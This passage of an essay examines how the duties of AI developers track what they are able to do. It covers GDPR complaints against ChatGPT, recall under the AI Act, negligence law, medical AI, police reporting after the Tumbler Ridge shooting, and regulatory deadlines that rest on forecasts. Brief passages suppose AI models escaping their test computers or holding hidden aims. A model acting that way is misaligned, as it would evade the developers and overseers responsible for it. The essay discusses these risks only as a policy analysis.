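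The report also made a much broader statement, that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* noted that this could have far-reaching consequences, because a developer cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained model. It also noted that the taskforce's views were preliminary.

The statement seems to reject "ought implies can" if taken literally, but it is more reasonable to read it as covering what OpenAI could have done before the model was finished. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply. Even if it could not correct what the finished model said about people, that was a foreseeable result of how it had built the model. It could have kept ChatGPT out of Europe, stopped it from answering questions about private individuals,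 or removed more personal data before training. The taskforce said that OpenAI must at least consider measures of the last kind.

This reading still leaves open how strict the standard should be. The GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, so it does not clearly require that a model never make a false statement about anyone. Under that stricter standard, no developer could offer a general-purpose chatbot in Europe. What counts as reasonable depends on the cost and the available methods, so an authority would have to look at what OpenAI could do. Blocking one false claim about one person is probably reasonable even if preventing all such claims is impossible.

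The authorities have had chances to decide. The privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority in April 2024 about inaccurate data in ChatGPT and about being unable to access the personal information it processes. noyb's case log *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the authority tried to broker a settlement but concluded in September that the case was not for Austria alone to decide. The complaint went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters, and was still pending in December 2025. noyb filed a second complaint in Norway in March 2025, about an answer that falsely accused a user of murdering two of his children and trying to murder the third. noyb wants OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. The Irish authority took the lead on that case too, and it was still pending in early 2026.

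Italy's authority reached a final decision in November 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the fine was for failing to report a data breach, training without a legal basis, poor transparency, missing age checks and failing to run a publicity campaign, but not for false statements. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because Ireland had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before Italy's decision. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

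PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) describes the fine as the only one any authority had imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI system. So the taskforce's statement about impossibility remained a preliminary opinion, and the Rome judgment did not test it.

### When the system is already in use

After release, a developer can no longer choose not to release a system, but it may be able to withdraw it. OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT in Italy after the Italian data protection authority ordered it on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority lifted the ban on 11 April, subject to conditions, and Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) dates the service's return to 28 April. OpenAI did not eliminate ChatGPT's false statements in those four weeks,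 but it was able to withdraw the system from a whole country.

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act relies on this ability. It applies to providers, meaning the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market under their own name. If a provider believes, or has reason to believe, that its system does not comply with the Act, it must immediately take action to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. A provider that does not know how to correct the fault can still withdraw, disable or recall the system. Ignoring the evidence does not remove the duty, since having *reason* to believe is enough.

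Lawniczak and Benzmüller classify this as a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which arises only when someone has violated another duty. Such obligations cause trouble in the simplest logic of duty. Taking recall as the corrective action, we can set out the problem like this:

1. The system ought to comply with the Act.
2. It ought to be the case that, if the system complies, the provider does not recall it.
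3. If the system does not comply, the provider ought to recall it.
4. The system does not comply.

The first two statements imply that the provider ought not to recall the system, while the last two imply that it ought to. One solution, which Lawniczak and Benzmüller tested on passages from the Act, is a logic that distinguishes ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally the system would comply and need no recall, but since it doesn't comply, the provider has to recall it. This logic can accommodate both sides of the dispute about Savanna, because it treats the original standard as an ideal obligation and the duty of repair as an actual one.

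Withdrawing a system can do more harm than never releasing it. A hospital that has relied on a model's checks for two years may have reassigned the staff who used to do them, so a sudden shutdown could endanger patients. The words "as appropriate" arguably allow a provider to choose a gentler remedy, such as limiting the system to the tasks it does reliably while the hospital rebuilds its own checks. Withdrawal also can't undo earlier harm. Switching off ChatGPT would not restore the reputation of someone its output had described as a murderer, so the developer might owe a correction or compensation as well.

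The hardest cases are those in which the developer cannot withdraw the model. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. The developer can remove the files from its own website, but it cannot delete the copies that others have made. If a serious flaw then comes to light, the developer would have been unable to recall every copy at any time since the duty to do so arose. Like Margo, it would therefore escape an all-things-considered duty even under Bassford's version of the principle. It could still publish a repaired model and warn users, but people who want to exploit the flaw would keep the old one.

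Any blame must therefore trace back to the release, which was the developer's last chance to keep control. This is a reason to require stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model through its own servers. Suppose testing has a one in ten chance of missing a flaw that would cause 40 injuries a week. If the developer can switch the model off after two weeks, the expected harm is 0.1 × 40 × 2 = 8 injuries. If the weights are public and people keep using copies at the same rate for two years, it is 0.1 × 40 × 104 = 416. To bring the expected harm back down to 8, the chance of missing the flaw would have to fall to about one in 500.

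## When a new ability creates a new duty

Gaining an ability does not automatically give an agent a new duty, even though losing an ability may remove one. For example, a developer that stores its users' conversations can read them all and sell them to advertisers, but it has no duty to do either.

Even so, new abilities often seem to bring new duties. A doctor in 1900 had no duty to treat pneumonia with penicillin, because nobody had discovered it. A doctor today who withholds an antibiotic from a patient who needs one may well be negligent. What changed was the means of fulfilling a much older duty to give competent care. The reasoning goes like this:

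1. An agent in a certain position ought to prevent a certain kind of harm if it can do so at a reasonable cost.
2. The agent has become able to do so.
3. Therefore, the agent ought to prevent the harm.

An invention can make step 2 true, but someone still has to defend step 1. They might appeal to a general duty, such as rescuing people in danger. They might also appeal to the agent's role, as with doctors and lifeguards, or to the agent's part in causing the harm. For example, a factory that pollutes a river ought to install a new filter, even if a passer-by who owns the same filter has no duty to install it.

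### From the power to help to a duty to help

The best-known defence of a general duty is Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer argues that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer thinks distance makes no moral difference, and he adds that modern communications and transport let relief agencies help a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as we could help a neighbour. Technology had therefore expanded what people ought to do without changing the moral principle.

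Critics usually object that this principle demands too much, since there is always another child to save. For AI developers, the difficulty is more often in judging whether preventing a harm would sacrifice something of comparable importance. A developer that scans private conversations to prevent violence sacrifices some of its users' privacy, and people disagree about how much that loss matters.

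Singer's principle also applies to everyone who could help, so it doesn't settle who should act first. On the *capacity view*, which the philosopher David Miller examined in "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), the responsibility falls on those best able to fulfill it. If several people on a beach see someone drowning, the strongest swimmer should go.

The obvious objection to tying duties to abilities is that it penalises capable developers. Suppose one developer spends $20 million on a system that detects users who are planning violence, while its competitor spends nothing. If only developers with such a system have a duty to report these users, the first developer takes on extra work and a risk of lawsuits that the second avoids. That gives other developers a reason not to build one.

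Part of the answer is to separate the duty to act from the duty to pay for it. The strongest swimmer should still attempt the rescue, but the others can share the cost. The competitor may also have a dynamic duty to build its own system, and a regulator could require every developer above a certain size to build one, so that nobody profits from remaining unable to act.

### The tugs without radios

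Negligence law requires reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable changes as tools improve. The standard example is *The T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by the Second Circuit, an American appeals court. The case concerned two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, that were towing coal barges north from Virginia in March 1928.

On 8 March, a government station at Arlington broadcast forecasts of strong easterly winds. According to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*, four other tugs on the same route sheltered behind the Delaware breakwater that evening, partly because of these forecasts. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* carried on and met a severe storm off New Jersey the next day, and two barges sank.

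Both tugs had radio receivers, but the sets belonged to the crew and did not work. The owner neither supplied nor supervised them, and the opinion, in the text from Occidental College, describes them as "partly a toy, partly a part of the equipment". The owner broke no general custom by not supplying radios, since only one company equipped its tugs with them and the rest relied on their crews.

Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. According to Casebriefs, an adequate receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable. Hand accepted that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but thought a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a new device. "Courts must in the end say what is required", he wrote. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* shows later courts quoting this passage.

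The owner already had a duty to provide seaworthy tugs, and radio changed what that duty required. Once the tugs were at sea without a working radio, their masters could not hear the evening forecast. The owner was therefore at fault earlier, when it could have bought one for each tug.

In a 1947 case, Hand expressed this kind of reasoning as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

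B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. If a $100 radio removes a 1% chance of losing a $50,000 barge, it saves $500 on average, so the owner should buy it. The formula has no term for custom, and it doesn't require anyone to buy a device merely because it exists.

### Doctors and hospitals that do not use AI

American malpractice law traditionally gave custom more weight than Hand did. A doctor who ignored a new tool was fairly safe from liability as long as other doctors ignored it too. That is beginning to change. Medical Economics (2025) reports that in May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a restatement that moves away from strict reliance on customary practice and towards reasonable care.

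Some of the best evidence that AI improves diagnosis comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 53,000 women in each group. Its detection results appeared in 2025.

| | Cancers found | Women recalled who did not have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with AI support | 338 | 772 |
| Two radiologists per scan, without AI | 262 | 765 |

A false alarm in breast screening means more scans, perhaps a biopsy, and some anxious weeks. In the trial, AI support led to only 7 more false alarms while finding 76 more cancers, and it reduced the radiologists' reading work. On these figures, false alarms are hardly a reason not to use it. However, at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that a doctor should defer to AI alone.

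Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* cites a lung cancer study in which AI software misclassified fewer British scans than human readers did and could rule out negative scans without missing cancers. The article argues that avoiding AI could itself be malpractice. Sara Gerke, a law professor, is more cautious, telling Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine the standard of care. The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* disagrees, arguing that the law has never required doctors to use every available tool.

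Under *The T. J. Hooper*, a patient suing a hospital for not using a particular AI tool would have to show that the tool was affordable, worked on patients and equipment like the hospital's, and would probably have caught what the doctor missed. AI support for breast screening comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a general chatbot that summarises medical papers.

It also matters whom the patient sues. A hospital can install a screening system, which a radiologist usually cannot do. A hospital that leaves its doctors to consult chatbots on their own phones is rather like the tug owner who relied on the crew's radios. AJMC (2026) reports that physicians are often held liable for errors involving AI, though hospitals can be liable too. When the complaint is that nobody used AI, the hospital seems a better defendant than the doctor.

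Where a hospital has the tool, a doctor who overrules it is not automatically negligent. A lower average error rate doesn't mean the AI is right about a particular patient, and the doctor may know something that the scan doesn't show. But a doctor who dismisses a warning from a reliable system without looking at the scan again will find that decision hard to defend.

Current law may also discourage doctors from using AI well. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an earlier analysis, which found that the legally safest way to use AI was to confirm what the doctor already intended to do. Doctors who use it only that way lose its benefit when it would have corrected a mistake. But doctors who rely on AI too much may lose skills they no longer practise, a trend that a June 2026 commentary in Physicians Practice calls "deskilling". A court applying Hand's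 formula should count that loss of skill as part of the burden.

### Developers that detect a dangerous user

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended contacting the police and that the company's public relations side overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part.

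OpenAI could clearly have reported the account. After the shooting, it wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had loosened its criteria and would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. The dispute is therefore about step 1 of the argument, and whether anything besides ability gave OpenAI a duty to act.

The families and the province rely heavily on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who held the man briefly and released him, but nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist with good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person (Fortune, 2026). This duty depends largely on the therapist's role,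 since American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger.

British Columbia's lawsuit tries several ways of supplying what ability alone lacks. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, lists eight claims, including these four, all of them untested in court:

| Claim | What it adds to OpenAI's ability to report |
|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | A role like that of the therapist in *Tarasoff* |
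| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI's public assurances that it detects and refers threats |
| Negligent entrustment | Supplying ChatGPT again to someone OpenAI had already banned |
| Aiding and abetting | Substantial help with the attack itself |

The claim about assurances does not require comparing OpenAI to a therapist, though the province may have to show that somebody relied on what OpenAI said. The entrustment claim is harder to make because OpenAI says it did not know about the shooter's second account until after the attack. On 7 December 2026, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* reported that OpenAI had asked the courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it has no special duty to warn of the kind a psychotherapist has. It also reported that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times.

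Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a separate California lawsuit that fits *Tarasoff* better in one respect. It alleges that OpenAI had flagged a stalker's account but warned none of the possible victims, who were identifiable because his chats named them.

### How many reports would be wrong

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so even a good detector will mostly flag harmless people. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the formula for the share of flags that are correct:

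share correct = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR))

Here π is the proportion of people who will be violent, and LR is how many times likelier a tool is to flag one of them than to flag someone who won't be. Pollanen studied tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. If π is 3%, a tool needs an LR of about 32 for half its flags to be correct, but existing tools have LRs of roughly 2 to 6.

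Violence is much rarer among chatbot users. Suppose that 100 of 10 million users are planning an attack, and that a system flags 90 of them along with 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Its likelihood ratio is 900, far higher than that of any tool in Pollanen's study, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Now suppose that human reviewers confirm 72 of the 90 real cases and wrongly confirm 1 in 100 of the others. The developer would report 172 people, of whom 72 (42%) were planning an attack.

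These figures are invented because developers do not publish real ones. They suggest that a duty to report every automated flag would be indefensible, but a duty to report the flags that trained reviewers confirm might be reasonable. Review takes staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up, but OpenAI can afford to hire more people.

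A wrong report can cause minor embarrassment or serious harm. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over apparent threats against its chief executive. Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026) says the man told a newspaper he was joking, and that nobody detained or charged him. But in September, police arrested a woman in Florida after Anthropic passed on messages in which she told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. People who fear such reports may also stop confiding in chatbots when they need help. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, admit that the evidence for this is indirect, such as a fall in visits to sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed government surveillance.

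Cheon and colleagues compared the policies of six American developers. They recommend reporting only after a person has reviewed the case, and normally only when the danger is serious and imminent and has an identifiable target. They would make an exception when a user has made concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, but the date or target is unclear. None of the six disclosed which facts lead to a report. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI promises to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk", but adds that a risk can qualify even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, means or timing.

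Others would go further and make reporting a legal duty. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) argues that AI companies should have a duty to protect or warn. Cheon and colleagues describe this duty as narrow and decided case by case. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, criticises the lack of required reporting. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes objects that forcing companies to set up surveillance is "probably a bridge too far".

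American law currently permits developers to report emergencies but does not require it. They must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. A similar law for violent threats would cover only the threats a developer knew about, so a developer could comply by never looking for them. Closing that loophole would mean requiring developers to monitor conversations, which Younes opposes. But the Tumbler Ridge case does not depend on a duty to monitor, because OpenAI had already found and closed the account.

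## How far a forecast can support a duty

OpenAI had already found the Tumbler Ridge account, so nobody had to predict whether it could. A legislature writing a rule in 2027 for 2029 has to predict more. It may forecast a danger, such as AI models learning to escape from the computers on which developers test them, or a safeguard, such as a reliable way to show that a model has no hidden aims. These two kinds of forecast support duties in different ways and require different levels of confidence.

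### Forecasting dangers and forecasting safeguards

A forecast of danger can justify preparation even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will escape by 2029 and do $1 billion of damage, and that stronger isolation would prevent this for $10 million. Under Learned Hand's formula, developers should pay for the isolation because it costs less than the expected damage of $50 million (5% of $1 billion). The same is true at any probability above 1%. Most likely no model will escape and the isolation will turn out to have been unnecessary, but developers can still meet this duty because they already know how to isolate a computer.

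This reasoning doesn't justify preparing for every imaginable danger. If the isolation cost $500 million, the probability would have to be above 50% to justify it.

A forecast about a safeguard concerns whether developers will be able to comply at all. Suppose again that the legislature requires every model to pass a test for hidden aims by January 2029. If the research fails, a developer that spent heavily on it will miss the deadline and be penalised, just like a developer that did nothing. In Vranas's terms, a developer with a 5% chance of a breakthrough is more like someone holding a lottery ticket than a worker waiting for payday.

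The legislature could instead forbid developers from offering any model that has not passed the test. Developers could always obey this rule by withdrawing their models, but people would then lose the use of those models. The legislature has to weigh that loss against what the rule might achieve.

### When a strict deadline is worth the risk

Suppose the legislature is choosing between this strict rule and a milder one that requires only the best tests available in 2027. If a technique for detecting hidden aims arrives in time, the strict rule does 30 units more good than the milder one, because developers use the technique and prevent some harm. If the technique doesn't arrive, the strict rule does 50 units worse, because developers have to withdraw useful models. With *p* as the probability that the technique arrives in time, the expected advantage of the strict rule is:

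30*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 80*p* − 50

This is positive when *p* is above 50/80, or 0.625. In general, if G is the gain and L is the loss, the strict rule is better when *p* is above L/(G + L).

Few forecasts are precise enough to distinguish a 60% chance from a 65% chance, although the legislature should choose the milder rule at 60% and the strict rule at 65%. A mistake this close to the threshold matters little, because the strict rule is worse by only 2 units on average at 60% and better by only 2 at 65%. A legislature that believes the chance is 90% when it is really 30% makes a much worse mistake, since it expects the strict rule to be better by 22 units when on average it is worse by 26.

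The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, regardless of who bears them. If the technique doesn't arrive, much of the loss falls on developers who did nothing wrong. The legislature could allow for this by requiring a probability well above 0.625, or by exempting developers from fines if they can show that they did the research.

### What a review clause adds

A review clause requires officials to check before the deadline whether the technique has arrived, and lets them postpone the deadline if it hasn't. Suppose this reduces the loss from 50 to 10, the amount developers have wasted preparing to comply. The expected advantage of the strict rule is then 40*p* − 10, so the legislature should prefer the strict rule whenever *p* is above 0.25.

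| Chance that the technique arrives | Strict rule without a review | Strict rule with a review |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −26 | +2 |
| 50% | −10 | +10 |
| 70% | +6 | +18 |

The review clause helps most when the technique is unlikely to arrive. But it can also make arrival less likely, because developers who expect a postponement may put less effort into the research. A rule without a review is worth 14 units if the technique has an 80% chance of arriving, and a rule with a review is worth the same if the chance is only 60%. So if the chance is 80% without the clause, the clause is worth including unless it lowers that chance by more than 20 percentage points.

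Officials can limit this effect by postponing the deadline only for developers that have published their research or paid for someone else's. They should also check whether the technique exists anywhere, since a developer that has neglected to buy it does not need more time. The review has to come early enough for developers to act on the result. If installing the technique takes nine months, developers facing a January 2029 deadline have to know by April 2028 whether it still applies.

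### Irreversible harm

The calculation changes if hidden aims could lead to irreversible harm. Suppose the milder rule would allow an additional 100 units of such harm and the strict rule would prevent it, either because the technique works or because developers withdraw their models. The strict rule now gains 130 if the technique arrives. If it doesn't, the loss of 50 becomes a gain of 50, because withdrawing the models prevents more harm than it causes. The strict rule is therefore better whatever the value of *p*, so the legislature no longer has to forecast whether the technique will arrive. It still has to be fairly confident about the danger and willing to enforce the withdrawal.

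OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something similar for developers to adopt voluntarily. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would commit not to cross certain capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. This commitment depends on whether the safeguard exists rather than on the date, so it cannot fall due too early. But progress could stop for a long time if the milestone proved very hard to reach.

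Developers would also need a good measure of capability. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss a dangerous ability gained in that stage.

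A rule can also do irreversible harm. A small developer that closes in 2028 because it expects to miss the deadline will not reopen when officials postpone the deadline. If such closures mean that a review reduces the loss only to 30, the strict rule is justified only if *p* is above 0.5, twice the previous threshold.

### Rules that change the odds

So far *p* has been fixed, but a deadline can lead developers to do more research. Suppose the technique has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029 under the milder rule and a 70% chance under the strict one. A legislature that used the 50% figure for both rules would reject the strict one, even though the strict rule would be 6 units better on average. Legislators have counted on this effect before, for instance when they set deadlines for car emissions that no existing engine could meet.

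The rule can also make the research less likely to succeed. If it drove away investors who would have funded the work, a 70% chance of success might fall to 50%, and a rule that looked worthwhile would do more harm than good.

The legislature should therefore ask how likely the technique is to exist *if* the strict rule becomes law. This is a conditional probability, like Brennan and Southwood's measure of feasibility. Surveys that cover only when experts expect a technique to exist don't measure this probability, because the experts may be assuming that no such law will pass.

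### How forecasts of AI capabilities have done

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress. The public and superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table includes some of Todd's examples and a forecast from a panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

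| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
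| Expert panel: longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: when AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, and was more optimistic than most. One reason for the error was that progress had sped up in 2024 and Todd wasn't sure it would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd corrected for this by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards.

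Some forecasts have been too bold. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked a well-known scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five famous predictions that have come due, and only one came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the most publicized predictions, so it is a poor guide to forecasts in general.

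The panel's longer forecasts are harder to turn into a deadline. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

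The panel's answers imply roughly a one in five chance of such systems by 2039 (25% of 80%), although a legislature that looked only at the median might put off preparing for them until the 2040s. That chance is easily enough to justify cheap preparations if the systems would be dangerous. It may also be too low, because a new model came close to the task length the panel forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed.

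### How fast AI is improving now

Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI is improving now. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

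That range matters a great deal when setting a deadline. Suppose officials expect a dangerous ability to appear after four more years of progress at the old pace. It would appear in two years at twice that pace, in about 44 months at 1.1 times, and in about 17 months at 2.9 times. A rule that took effect in two years would therefore arrive well before the ability in the slowest case, but about seven months after it in the fastest.

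Even informed people did not expect this much acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that better AI could speed up research further, producing still better AI, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration may instead be a one-time increase. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic may have had the same increase a year later.

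A similar disagreement concerns OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and may now be catching up all at once. If so, extending the recent trend to 2029 would greatly overestimate what models will be able to do by then.

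Rule-writers don't have to decide who is right if the review clause lets officials bring a deadline forward as well as postpone it. A clause that allows only postponement guards against overestimates of AI, but forecasters have underestimated it more often.

### Forecasts of safeguards

Nobody appears to have kept a comparable record of forecasts about safeguards. Most questions in forecasting surveys are about when AI will reach a certain score or earn a certain amount. Few are about when developers will be able to detect a model's hidden aims or stop users from getting around its restrictions, even though a strict deadline depends on those forecasts.

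The closest thing to an exception is a forecasting contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites it as evidence that experts underestimate AI, because scores on difficult mathematics and general knowledge rose faster than the forecasters expected. They predicted a mathematics score of 12.7% for June 2022, and the best system reached 50.3%. But the contest also tested robustness, meaning how often a system recognised images correctly after an attacker had subtly altered them. The forecasters predicted a score of 70.4% for the same date, and the best system reached only 66.6%.

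One image test from 2022 is very weak evidence about safeguards in 2029, but it shows that forecasters can underestimate progress in capabilities and overestimate progress in safety in the same year. A legislature should therefore not raise its estimate of *p* just because AI has improved faster than expected.

Evidence about current safeguards also gives reason for caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that progress on worst-case robustness is slow and that attackers still get past developers' protections at a high rate. A test for hidden aims might depend on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Some developers already use it to supplement their safety tests, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the practical value these techniques add as unclear. A breakthrough by 2029 is still possible,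 especially if AI speeds up safety research too. But a *p* of 0.625 for such a test would be hard to defend, and a legislature that wanted a strict deadline would probably need a review clause.

### Forecasts by the companies themselves

Developers know more than anyone else about their own models and research, so rule-makers often have to rely on their forecasts. But these forecasts may be self-serving, and the bias can go in either direction. A developer may benefit from predicting fast progress when it is raising money, and slow progress when a dangerous ability would bring stricter duties. It also has reason to call a safeguard unattainable if it wants to avoid a deadline, or imminent if it wants permission to build a more powerful model.

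Anthropic's reports in 2026 illustrate the problem. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at twice the normal pace, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote less confidently in a private version of the document, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra notes that by early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold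 for dramatic acceleration.

This sequence does not prove that Anthropic slanted its estimates to suit its audience. Progress continued between August and November, and a company that misleads investors risks being sued. But the public could not tell whether it had, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders dependent on the few people who have seen the evidence.

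Outside reviewers can also find ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small to show much. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release.

Developers' forecasts deserve some weight. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were more accurate than superforecasters, despite having more to gain from optimism. Todd found that things the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months, so a regulator could allow for a delay of up to a year. Regulators can't make a similar correction to forecasts of safeguards, because nobody has checked enough of them to know how far off they usually are. Regulators could start by requiring developers to publish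 dated forecasts of their own safety research, with probabilities, and by scoring those forecasts each year.

A review clause reduces the incentive to misstate a forecast. Suppose a developer believes a technique has a 70% chance of arriving but tells the legislature 40%. Without a review, the legislature would adopt the strict rule only if the probability were above 62.5%, so the false figure would lead it to reject the rule. With a review, the threshold falls to 25%, and the legislature would adopt the rule on either figure.

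Regulators could also constrain developers whichever forecast they give. A developer that forecast a safeguard by 2029 would have to accept the strict deadline, and one that forecast no safeguard would have to accept a limit on the capability of its models until the safeguard existed. Developers could then no longer call the safeguard unattainable and keep building more powerful models without it.

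## How law ties duties to changing technology

Legislators wrote rules for changing technology long before AI. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that law should not command the impossible, because it is meant to guide conduct and people cannot follow an impossible command.

Fuller saw why a lawmaker might be tempted to demand more than people can do. A good teacher sometimes does this to stretch pupils, then congratulates them on how far they got. But when nobody meets a law's demands, officials must either punish people who were unable to comply, which is unjust, or ignore the violations, which weakens respect for the law.

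Some environmental laws have nevertheless demanded more of whole industries than they could yet do, as Fuller's teacher does with pupils, and the results were better than his argument might suggest. Those results depended heavily on how lawmakers worded the duty and who could change the deadline.

### Four legal devices

Suppose a legislature wants AI developers to improve their safety filters. One developer's filter misses 20 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. Filters that meet accepted good practice miss 5, a few laboratories have reached 2 with an experimental method, and nobody has reached 1. The legislature could write the duty in several ways.

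| Device | Date at which ability counts | Whose ability counts | What this developer must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
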